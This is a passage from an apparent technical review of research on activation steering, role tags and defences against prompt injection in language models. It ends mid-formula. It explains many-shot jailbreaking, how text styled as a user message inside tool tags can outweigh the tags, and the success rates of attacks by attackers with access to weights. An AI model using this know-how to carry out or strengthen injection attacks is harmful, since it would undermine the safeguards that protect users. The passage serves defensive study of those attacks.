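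It is tempting to picture this kind of correction as a backup that switches on when something goes wrong. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue against that picture. They studied self-repair, in which researchers delete one component of a network and others seem to compensate. In four models that judged statements true or false, one or two neurons (single units of the feedforward parts) carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers turned that signal from its normal value, λ = 1, through zero to its opposite, λ = −1, and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict. A backup that switches on would stay flat until the signal fell below some level. Instead the contributions followed straight lines,

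E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the component's contribution when the signal is zero, and γ is a fixed slope. For 68 of the 81 components the slope was reliably different from zero, and 52 of those worked against the main signal. They do so in the undamaged model as well, so deleting the main signal only exposes an opposition that was there all along.

That result is consistent with the jumps, because Janiak and colleagues mixed whole activations after the first layer, while Ahmad and colleagues varied one or two neurons much later in the network, where fewer layers remain to flatten the change. But it does mean that compensation alone isn't evidence of a switch, since a sum of graded effects can also produce it.

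### Concepts on circles and curves

A refusal direction treats refusal as a position on a line, but some concepts need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another, and use these circles to work out which day or month comes a given number of steps later. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) fitted smooth curves through the activations for days, months, letters and ages. Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday moved probability through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. Steering in a straight line cut across the circle, and probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. At the midpoint of the line, the model sometimes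 gave unrelated tokens more probability than any single day.

A smooth circle of activations can still contain separate states. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the weekday experiment in the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, but steered at layer 2 instead of layer 28. Behaviour changed in steps, shifting little near each day and rapidly between days. The transition was smooth only near the output.

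The gaps between days also didn't seem to mean anything. Moving the activation halfway from one day toward the next changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in another direction changed it by one to two hours. When a sentence could refer to either of two days, the activation moved toward the centre of the circle on one day's side, not into the gap between them. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are a discrete concept, and that something like colour might behave differently. Role tags and mode flags usually have discrete values too, so this limitation matters less for controls.

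With a two-valued control, the average activations for the two settings always lie on a straight line, whatever the shape of the space around them. But there may be no text that produces the activations between them. Steering halfway from compliance to refusal would then test how the network handles a strange activation rather than a borderline request. If the weekday result carries over, a borderline request would look like a weak version of one state rather than a blend of the two. Controls with more values, such as a set of five role tags, can spread over several dimensions, so pushing an activation from "user" toward "tool" may also move it closer to "system" or further from it.

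Surrounding text moves the states as well. In natural text, activations for the same weekday scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 of the radius apart. Most of that scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted the shared shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 and seven clear clusters appeared. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) similarly describes activations in general by the region each one lies in and how it varies within that region. If role tags behave like weekdays, two roles could be easy to tell apart within each conversation but still overlap when a probe has to use one boundary for all conversations.

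## How does behaviour change as a control gets stronger?

Researchers can gradually increase the strength of a steering vector or the number of examples of a behaviour in a prompt, though a role tag has no intermediate values. As the control gets stronger, behaviour often changes little at first, then a lot over a short range, and then levels off. Simply adding influences together also produces this switch-like pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the model contains a switch.

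### Building a steering vector

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use a common recipe called contrastive activation addition. They start with questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", where the statement is one that, for example, a psychopath would accept or reject. They run the model on each question with the answer that fits the persona, and again with the opposite answer. Each time they record the activation at the last token in one layer. The steering vector is

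d = (average activation with the fitting answer) − (average activation with the opposite answer).

The answer that fits the persona is "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so averaging cancels the difference between those two words. It also removes most of what is specific to each question, and what remains should mostly reflect the persona. The choice of layer matters a lot. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering worked best at layer 12 and had no clear effect at most other layers.

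### Adding up log-odds

Bigelow and colleagues treat the model's answers as if they came from Bayesian reasoning about two hypotheses, that the speaker has the persona or doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds after seeing some evidence are the log-odds beforehand plus a term for how much better one hypothesis predicts that evidence than the other. Their full model is

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

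where m is the steering strength and N the number of examples in the prompt. The constant b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples. The researchers fit a, b, γ and α separately for each model and persona.

The term a·m comes from the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose a linear probe gives the log-odds of the persona as w·v + k, where v is the activation. Steering replaces v with v + m·d, so the log-odds become

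w·(v + m·d) + k = (w·v + k) + m(w·d).

The last part doesn't contain v, so the push adds the same amount for every input, and a is w·d. This step assumes that the model's answer follows the probe's reading, which isn't guaranteed.

The term γN^(1−α) represents the evidence from the examples. An ideal reasoner would get the same amount of evidence from each example, so the total would grow in proportion to N. Earlier studies found that models' predictions improve more slowly than that, following a power law, as if the nth example had a weight proportional to n^(−α). Adding these weights from 1 to N gives roughly N^(1−α)/(1−α), and γ includes the constant factor 1/(1−α).

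To get a probability from the log-odds, we use

p = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)).

Equal steps in log-odds produce an S-shaped curve in probability. Moving the log-odds from −6 to −5 raises the probability only from 0.25% to 0.67%, while moving them from −0.5 to 0.5 raises it from 38% to 62%. The increases become small again as the probability approaches 100%.

### A worked example

In an invented example with b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds without steering are √N − 6. The last column of the table includes steering that adds 2 to the log-odds.

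| Examples (N) | Log-odds without steering | Probability without steering | Probability with a push of +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.25% | 1.8% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | 50% |
| 25 | −1 | 27% | 73% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 49 | 1 | 73% | 95% |

The same push adds less than 2 percentage points at N = 0 but 46 points at N = 25, so a developer who tested it only on an empty prompt would conclude that it has little effect.

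Behaviour reaches 50% where the log-odds are zero, which happens at

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

In the example, the crossover point is 6² = 36 without steering and 4² = 16 with the push. A push of −2 would move it to 8² = 64. On a chart of m against N, these points form a border between the usual behaviour and the persona.

The border looks more abrupt when the terms are larger. Going from 10% to 90% always takes about 4.4 units of log-odds. In the case above, that means going from 14 to 67 examples, so the change is gradual. Multiplying b and γ by ten leaves the crossover at N = 36, but nearly all of the change then happens between 33 and 39 examples. This would look like a switch from outside, but behaviour would still depend on a sum, so adding 20 to the log-odds would move the crossover down to 16. A control can therefore pass the test of sharpness but fail the test of dominance,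 because other influences can still move the point where behaviour flips.

### Tests on personas

Putting dozens or hundreds of examples into a prompt is called many-shot in-context learning. In 2024 Anil and colleagues described an attack that uses it, "many-shot jailbreaking", in which a long run of examples of bad behaviour overcomes a model's training. Bigelow and colleagues used up to 128 examples, formatted as exchanges between a user and an assistant who always answers in character. Their five main datasets cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They picked personas that models rarely show unprompted but can adopt within 128 examples, so that they could see the whole curve of behaviour against number of examples.

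For each combination of steering strength and number of examples, they averaged the probability of an in-character answer over 100 random sets of examples. They fitted the formula's four constants to these averages with some steering strengths held out, then predicted the averages at those strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions correlated with the actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over the five datasets, and predicted and actual crossover points correlated at 0.97. The two correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and both were 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B took up the personas after only a few examples, but the formula still fitted with a correlation of 0.98.

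The match on probabilities is less impressive than it sounds, because large parts of the chart are flat, close to 0% or 100%, and most of the held-out strengths lie between strengths used in the fit. Predicting the crossover points is harder, and the fitted model does that well too. It also worked on a task without personas, in which the language model had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences (0.96). It did somewhat worse on traits that the language model already tends to show (0.87).

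Steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model may represent the personas non-linearly or not at all, or that their method produced a poor steering vector.

A more basic limitation is that the formula fits averages over 100 sets of examples. If each set made the model flip abruptly from 0% to 100%, but at a different N, the average could still be the same smooth S-shaped curve. The good fit therefore supports additive effects on average, but it doesn't rule out an abrupt switch within a single conversation.

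### When the push gets too strong

The formula holds only at steering strengths from about −3 to 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two datasets. Beyond that, the probability of an in-character answer moves toward 50%, which is chance for a yes-or-no question, even when the prompt is full of examples. The formula is a sum, so a very large a·m should instead push the probability to 0% or 100%. Strong enough steering seems to move the activation out of the region where the model can use it.

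*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) predicts something similar for individual tokens. As steering gets stronger, most tokens related to the target concept should become more probable up to a peak and then less probable, while a single one keeps becoming more probable. In practice, McKenzie and colleagues found that weak steering had little effect and strong steering led to repetitive text. Llama-3.3-70B corrected itself most often at intermediate strengths, just below the point where its answers typically went badly off topic.

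### The same push on different inputs

If a push adds a·m whatever the input, it should never make the desired answer less likely. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues tested this on 36 multiple-choice datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). They measured how much steering changed the log-odds of the desired answer against the other one, which corresponds to a·m.

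Steering worked on average, but it moved the log-odds the wrong way for about a third of the inputs, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. An average effect of +2 might consist of +5 for two-thirds of the inputs and −4 for the rest. The model is old, but the result contradicts the idea that steering gives every input the same push. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at normal strengths. Very strong steering almost always moved the log-odds, but it often made the text incoherent or irrelevant.

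Steering works better when the activations with and without the behaviour are well separated. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six newer models on 38 datasets. They measured this separation by dividing the squared distance between the two average activations by the total spread within the two groups. The ratio correlated at 0.76 with steerability, which they define as the slope of the log-odds against steering strength.

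They also made artificial activations in which they knew the concept's true direction, and the ratio mainly tracked how close the steering vector came to it. So when examples scatter widely, the difference of the averages may be a poor estimate of that direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) suggests that many behaviours aren't represented along a straight line, which would be harder to fix. In that case, more examples would only give a more precise estimate of a direction that doesn't fit the behaviour.

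*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) seems to contradict the result on separation. Across 50 behaviours, it found that the distance between the two average activations explained only 0.2% of the variation in steering success. But the paper didn't divide this distance by the spread of the activations, and a large distance doesn't help much if individual activations are scattered even more widely. It also scored how strongly a trait came through in the model's output instead of comparing two fixed answers. Either difference could explain the conflict.

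### Side effects on other behaviours

The derivation of a·m also assumes that the directions for different concepts are nearly at right angles, so pushing along one barely affects the others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested how often that holds in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered about 50 behaviours one at a time, at five strengths each, and had another language model score the replies on 67 behaviours.

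Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 per steered behaviour. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.007 for random directions. Scores changed almost linearly with steering strength as long as the text stayed readable. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. Steering tended to make replies more elaborate or more terse, whatever its intended target.

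Many side effects between two behaviours occurred in only one direction or had opposite signs in the two directions. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs. The similarity between two steering vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict these differences, and it explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A developer therefore can't show that a vector is safe by checking that it points away from the refusal direction.

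*SteeringSafety* (2025) examined 990 changes in behaviours that nobody meant to steer and found that 515 were harmful. The harmful changes were also typically larger, making up 84.3% of the total when each change was weighted by the square of its size.

Some side effects of steering follow the way a model arranges related concepts. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model rate how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting a story was after each sentence. The ratings moved along a curved surface with related emotions close together, and the model's activations had a similar layout. Steering toward happiness shifted the path toward the happy part of the surface and also changed the other ratings, so the model had no separate control for each emotion.

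### After the push ends

If steering puts a model into a regime, the effect should persist after the steering is removed. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this by adding a steering vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later layer in the same forward pass. When they subtracted it early, the task-specific effect disappeared, so the steering hadn't started anything that could continue without it. Some of the effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network, where unrelated vectors of the same size had also begun to change the answer.

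The same researchers also produced a case where an internal change does act as a new state. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to solve a puzzle with eight states, writing down the current state after every move. They then edited the activation at one of those written tokens to encode the opposite value, leaving the visible text unchanged. In two versions of the puzzle, the model computed its next state from the edited value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match. A network can therefore store a discrete value and compute from it, at least when it has been trained to write the value down.

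Even a short push can affect a whole reply, as Finlayson and colleagues found when they pushed one token toward refusal. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the last token of the prompt. In four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token. It could even change the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning.

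As with that push, the reply's opening words may carry the effect. Later tokens also keep attending to the steered token's altered activation, as they would to an extra word in the prompt. Zhu and Zhu say their experiments can't separate a lasting internal state from the effect of the generated text.

Behaviours also persist from one turn of a conversation to the next. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) measures this with two probabilities, the chance that a behaviour continues if it occurred in the last turn and the chance that it stays absent if it didn't. If the last turn made no difference, the two would add up to 1. For instance, if a model makes something up in 30% of the turns that follow a fabrication and 10% of the turns that don't, the sum is 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. The paper finds this persistence in real conversations with models, but the earlier turns are still in the input, so the text alone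 could be the cause.

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, varied how much of that text remains. He had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini continue its own output for 30 steps, inserted a passage partway through, and clustered the outputs by content. About 40 inserted tokens were enough for 50% of runs to end in a different cluster from a matching run without the insertion. But two undisturbed runs from the same prompt also ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, so chance accounts for much of the 50%.

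Lasting changes were rarer and depended on how much text the loop kept. Kaplanski counted runs that left their original cluster right after the insertion and were still outside it at the end. With 400 inserted tokens, about 36% of runs did so when the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, and about 50% did when it kept everything. In the shorter version, the inserted passage had usually been dropped by the end. When the loop kept everything and the insertion was 1,500 tokens, the share rose to 75–80%. The gap at 400 tokens is modest, and clusters of text aren't internal states, but the pattern suggests that much of the effect lasts only while the inserted passage stays in the input.

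### A tag as one more term

Steering and prompting can have the same effect on a small part of the network. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, changing the activation of an existing token can give an attention head exactly the output it would have had with an extra token in the prompt. The proof covers one layer at a time and holds all other activations fixed. The match also gets worse as the attending token changes, so the result doesn't extend to a whole reply.

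Still, it makes one inference reasonable. If an added token can act like a push, and a push adds to the log-odds, then a role tag may be one more term in the sum:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α) + t,

where t is the tag's contribution. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to examples and steering, not to role tags, so this remains a guess. There is also a reason for caution about scale. The steering vectors that worked for Shih and colleagues were 26 and 77 times as long as the typical difference between the activations that the two kinds of prompt produced naturally. When the researchers shrank them to that natural size, almost no effect remained. A tag's influence arrives through many layers and attention heads at ordinary sizes, so it may not combine with other influences in the way a large artificial push does.

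The guess is easy to test by measuring the curve with and without the tag. A tag that adds a term would shift the curve sideways, while one that sets up a regime would flatten it. In the worked example, suppose that a user supplies the examples of bad behaviour and that a system tag on a rule against it contributes t = −3. The crossover then moves from 36 examples to 81, but the curve keeps rising, so an attacker who adds enough examples still gets through. A tag that set up a regime would instead lower γ, making the examples count for less. If it cut γ from 1 to 0.1, the crossover would move to 3,600 examples, and with γ at zero no number of examples would be enough.

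## Does a model recognise who wrote a text by its role tag?

A role tag is meant to establish who wrote each part of a model's input. If the model just adds the tag to other evidence of authorship, that evidence should be able to outweigh it. Ye and colleagues tested this inside four open-weight models and found that a text's style usually outweighs its tag. In the one model where they also varied position, position outweighed the tag too.

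### How role probes work

Ordinary chats are poor training data for a role probe because the style of the text varies with its tag. Text in user tags tends to contain questions, and text in reasoning tags tends to sound like someone thinking aloud, so a probe could label every role correctly from style alone.

Ye and colleagues used web text that doesn't come from conversations. For each model, they put each of 250 passages of 1,024 tokens inside system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags in turn, so the words were the same for every role. They also controlled for position. Some templates put the final answer after a block of reasoning, which would leave answers further from the start than other text, so the researchers filled that block with random text and added matching filler before the other roles' tags.

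At each layer, they trained a probe that gives every role r a score and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax:

P(r) = e^(w_r·v + b_r) / Σ_s e^(w_s·v + b_s).

Here v is one token's activation, w_r and b_r are the learned weights and constant for role r, and the sum runs over all the roles. The probe was trained only on the tokens of the passage, not on the tags, so it can succeed only if the tag has changed the activations of the words after it through attention. A reasoning reading of 85% means that, by the probe's measure, a token's activation closely resembles those of text inside reasoning tags.

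Before relying on a probe, the researchers checked that it was accurate on new web text and that it identified the right roles in real conversations, although its training data included none.

### Style against tags

The researchers began with a short chat in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gives advice on growing tomatoes. They ran the chat with the correct tags, with no tags, and with all of it inside user tags, and averaged the middle-layer readings for each kind of text.

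| Kind of text and reading | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning style, read as reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Assistant style, read as assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User style, read as user | 74% | 75% | 82% |

The tags made little difference. Even inside user tags, the reasoning-style text had a user reading of only 2%.

One chat about tomatoes doesn't prove much, so the researchers repeated the test on four models with 200 real conversations. Each model wrote its own assistant replies, so that the style matched what it normally produces. The case that matters most for security is user-style text inside tool tags, because a prompt injection often looks like that. (A prompt injection is an instruction that someone plants in an email, web page or other content that the model should only read.)

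| Model | User reading in user tags | User reading in tool tags | Tool reading in user tags | Tool reading in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 3.8% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 4.1% | 19.5% |

User-style text inside tool tags still had user readings of 76–88%. If tags determined the readings, the user reading would be close to 0% and the tool reading close to 100%. Assistant-style text was even harder to relabel, with assistant readings of 85–98% inside tool tags. Style affected the readings more than the tags did from the early layers onward.

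To confirm that style was the cause, Ye and colleagues had another model rewrite reasoning-style passages from user messages in ordinary prose with the same content. In gpt-oss-20b, the passages' average reasoning reading was 79% before the rewrite, higher than the 68% average for the model's real reasoning. It fell to 29% after the rewrite, and the passages then read mostly as user text (63%).

Cues as small as a missing space can matter. In this model's template, reasoning starts immediately after a tag, so an opening "The" has no space before it, and the tokenizer treats it as a different token from a mid-sentence "The". The version without a space strongly raised the reasoning reading, while the version with a space didn't. This is probably because reasoning tags and reasoning style nearly always occur together in training, so predicting the text rarely requires a network to represent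 them separately.

### Position and the system tag

System messages normally come first, so position is another cue to who wrote a text. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system message, correctly tagged, at token 100. If the tag determined the reading, the system reading would have jumped at that point.

Untagged chat at the very start scored close to 100% as system text, and the score fell almost steadily from there. The real system message scored only about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. When the system message came first instead, its score started high but dropped quickly with each token. Dilution in a long input can't explain this, because 100 tokens is a very short distance. The probes couldn't have learned the link between position and score either, since their training data put every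 role at the same positions. The link must come from the model, although the researchers tested only this one and caution that developers train models on system messages in very different ways.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, had already found a similar shortcut from behaviour alone. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to treat system text as instructions and user text as data. In one test, they used the system message to instruct the model to answer yes or no depending on whether the user's text contained a password. The user's text included an attempt to make the model say another word. The model got every case right, but its success rate fell below 50% when the researchers put general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the password instruction.

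The added sentences might have distracted the model, so Wang and colleagues also tried changing only the position numbers, to make the instruction appear further from the start. Again, the model gradually stopped treating it as an instruction. It seemed to have learned to treat whatever comes first as the system's instruction and everything later as equal in rank.

Wang and colleagues found another shortcut when they swapped the contents of the system and user messages. The model's answers hardly changed, because it had learned to treat certain tasks, such as checking grammar, as instructions wherever they appeared. Extra training examples reduced both shortcuts, but the researchers expect others would appear. They suggest leaving a large gap in the position numbers between system and user text, which substantially improved role separation in their tests. The shortcuts might come from narrow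 training, since the fine-tuning set had only about 2,300 examples. The position result for gpt-oss-20b makes that less likely, because OpenAI trained that model for general use.

### Is there any boundary?

Ye and colleagues conclude that "the boundary does not exist in latent space", meaning the space of activations. Their own method shows that this claim is too strong. A probe trained on passages that differ only in their role tags can work only if the tags affect the activations, and these probes were accurate on new web text. When the words give no hint of who wrote them, the tag determines which role the probes detect.

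Tags also have some effect when they conflict with style. Moving user-style text from user tags to tool tags raised the tool reading in all four models, from zero to 9.3% in gpt-oss-20b and by a factor of 2.7 to 4.8 in the others. The log-odds of the user reading, which are approximate because they come from average readings, fell by about 3.9 in gpt-oss-20b and by 0.3 to 0.7 in the others. In an appendix, the researchers more cautiously call tags "weak offsets" to the effect of style, which fits the numbers much better. Tags pass the separation test on neutral text but already fail the dominance test before the model starts writing.

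The activations might also contain more information about the tag than these readings suggest. A probe trained on neutral text finds directions that separate the tags, but style moves activations along the same directions. Training a probe on text that deliberately mismatches tags and styles might reveal a direction that depends on the tag alone. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this, using probes trained on prompts designed to rule out shortcuts based on individual words. In an ordinary fine-tuned model, the probes could reliably tell instructions from data after several layers. That model's input also explained which part was which, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But a model may well have usable information about roles and still use it poorly, as Gemma did when it correctly reported a conflict and broke the English-only rule anyway.

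It's also unclear whether a high reasoning reading shows who the model identifies as the author or only which style of text it predicts next. A token's activation has to help predict the next token, and a reasoning tag makes reasoning-style text more likely to follow.

The readings are related to behaviour, whatever they measure. In 1,000 trials on gpt-oss-20b, the model obeyed 2% of injected instructions in the group with the lowest user readings and 70% in the group with the highest. The balance of system and user readings also partly predicted which of two conflicting instructions the model would follow (AUROC 0.74, where 0.5 is chance).

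All of this evidence comes from linear probes of four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Linear probes could miss a role that a network represents along a curve, and nobody has published such readings for the leading commercial models. *Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) cites reports that even Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 can confuse assistant and user turns, so the problem has probably not disappeared with scale.

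### Role probes as detectors

If a model represents injected instructions as having the wrong role, a developer might use role probes to catch them. Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*. They gave each model 2,000 inputs with an injection and 1,000 harmless ones, and compared five detectors that use internal signals. The role probe had an AUROC of 0.707 on Qwen, the lowest of the five, and 0.770 on Gemma, the second highest.

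The probe was better at detecting injections that the model followed (0.822 and 0.802) than those it didn't (0.631 and 0.757). We would expect this if the probe's reading reflects how much authority the model gives a text, because an injection that the model treats as plain data should look harmless. But even for successful attacks, the probe ranked a harmless input as more suspicious in about one comparison in five. A detector that measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the trusted instruction reached 0.949 and 0.887.

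These results test the original finding only indirectly. Gupta and Tembey measured how much the untrusted text read as system text, while Ye and colleagues measured how much it read as user text. Gupta and Tembey also used a single prompt format and replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that worked. Still, the results suggest that role readings are too noisy to be the only basis for blocking an input.

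### Marking the role on every token

A role tag marks only where a message begins and ends. The words inside have the same embeddings whoever wrote them, so the network has to infer their role from context. Several research groups have changed the network so that the harness can mark every token with its role.

This also changes what the continuity theorem implies. If the harness relabels a 50,000-token web page from "data" to "user", it changes 50,000 of the network's inputs instead of the few in a tag, so the effect no longer has to fade as the page gets longer. The theorem still applies to a short system rule in a growing session.

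Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, use the simplest kind of mark:

input = token embedding + role vector.

During fine-tuning, the model learns four role vectors, one each for system, user, data and output. They add only 16,384 parameters to a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, Llama-2-13B resisted an average of 50.6% of injections in its data with special tokens around each part, and 66.4% with role vectors. When the training data included similar attacks, both versions resisted more than 99%. The role vectors then helped mainly with unfamiliar attacks, raising resistance from 82.9% to 90.3%. On another benchmark with more kinds of attack, the average gain was up to 18.7 percentage points.

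ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens instead of shifting them. It splits each embedding into pairs of numbers and turns every pair by 90°:

(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁).

The rotated embedding has the same length as the original and is at right angles to it, because x₁·(−x₂) + x₂·x₁ = 0. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to use it.

Zverev and colleagues trained six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, without examples of attacks. They then placed a stray instruction either among the real instructions or in the data. They took the stray instructions that a model carried out when they were among the real ones, and measured the share it ignored when they were in the data. This share is the separation score. ASIDE raised it by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over the same models with special tokens and an explanatory prompt.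 On four sets of injection attacks, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, from 15.3% to 8.8%, from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. Attacks by the user were harder to stop, and ASIDE brought no improvement on one of the four benchmarks that test them.

To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers gave the stray instructions ordinary embeddings and left the rest of the data rotated. The model then followed almost twice as many of those instructions.

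In the same experiments, the role vectors of Wu and colleagues gave almost no improvement over the ordinary models. The two groups used different models and training data, and nobody has established which difference matters. Probe results may explain why the role vectors helped so little. A probe can tell instructions from data perfectly at the input with either design, but its accuracy later falls to about the level of an ordinary model with role vectors, while it stays higher throughout with ASIDE.

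### Keeping the mark alive

If a mark fades on its way through the network, one solution is to add it again at every layer. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2025) does this with a separate set of learned role vectors for each layer. Kariyappa and Suh tested it against an attacker who uses the model's weights to search for text that triggers a chosen reply. In the most favourable case, the attack success rate was 4.1%, compared with 38% for the better of the two input-only methods. In the least favourable case, it was 2.8%, compared with 4%.

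Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, blame the fading partly on normalisation, which shrinks a small added vector when the rest of the embedding is large. They let the model learn how strongly to scale the mark. They also add a term to the attention scores that depends only on who wrote the two tokens:

score = content match + b(role of reader, role of source).

A strongly negative b makes the assistant's tokens attend less to untrusted text. With b = −5, for example, each untrusted token's weight before normalisation falls to 0.7% of what it would otherwise be. If b were too low, the model couldn't read a page it had to summarise, but the researchers report that attacks almost never succeeded and the model lost little usefulness.

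Penman leaves the original model unchanged and trains small add-on networks that edit the activations of marked text at every layer except the first. In Qwen3.5-9B, marking the data raised the separation score from 24.3% to 98.8%. A fixed vector at each layer did nearly as well (98.4%), so placing the mark on the right tokens seems to matter more than the mark's exact form.

However, the separation score doesn't prove that a model uses the marks. A version that Penman fine-tuned with no marker scored 97.8%, though it became much worse at following extra instructions that it should have followed. Penman also found errors in the grading of the separation test and in the code that Zverev and colleagues used for one of their attack benchmarks, so the exact figures for ASIDE may change.

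### Untested at scale

The role vectors, ASIDE, the layer-by-layer vectors and Penman's add-ons have been tested only on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Most of those tests used a single exchange, whereas an agent may work through hundreds of turns. ASIDE separates text only into instructions and data. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends role vectors to a five-level hierarchy, but its model is in the same size range, at 8 billion parameters. All of these designs depend on the harness labelling text correctly, which is easy for a tool's output but harder when a user pastes an email into a message.

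*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that position numbers can't guarantee that a model will separate instructions from data, but that a source tag could in theory, if nobody can forge it and every layer preserves it. The paper names ASIDE as an early example, but ASIDE seems to fall short of the second condition, because it rotates the embeddings only at the input and nothing forces later layers to keep the distinction.

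A model's response to a mark comes from training and also depends on the marked text, so even an unforgeable mark doesn't guarantee how the model will respond. Penman's add-ons stopped nearly all attacks written without knowledge of the defence. An attacker with access to the weights succeeded on 72% of 50 test items, and on 14% after the add-ons were trained further against such attacks.

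## Which instruction wins when roles conflict, and how much does training help?

Training determines whether a model obeys an instruction, even when the model correctly recognises who wrote it. Developers train models to follow the higher-ranked of two conflicting instructions, but in many open-weight models the order of the instructions matters more than their rank. Training can make violations much rarer. In OpenAI's own tests of its GPT-6 models, users almost never manage to override a higher-ranked message. It's less clear whether these models have learned the rule or only give the right reply a higher probability.

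### An exact rule

Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024, ranking system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results. OpenAI later added a developer role between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule in terms of sets of replies. B₀ is the set of all possible replies, and Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting from the top. Then

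Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if that intersection contains any replies,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise.

The model should pick its reply from the last set. Each instruction narrows the choice, unless that would leave nothing to choose from.

Suppose a system message forbids revealing the PIN 1234, the user asks for an answer in French that includes the PIN, and a tool result contains an instruction to answer in German. The system message rules out every reply that contains the PIN, so the model should ignore the user's request to include it. The user's request for French rules out replies in German, so the model should also ignore the tool result's instruction. It should answer in French without revealing the PIN.

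This works only if we apply the rule to one instruction at a time. If Cᵢ contained only the replies that satisfy both of the user's requests, the intersection would be empty and the model would ignore the request for French as well. The rule also needs a tie-break for instructions of equal rank. In a prompt that Guo and colleagues use to check replies, the later instruction takes priority.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, get the same behaviour from a sum. They give each instruction the weight

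w = M^(K−A),

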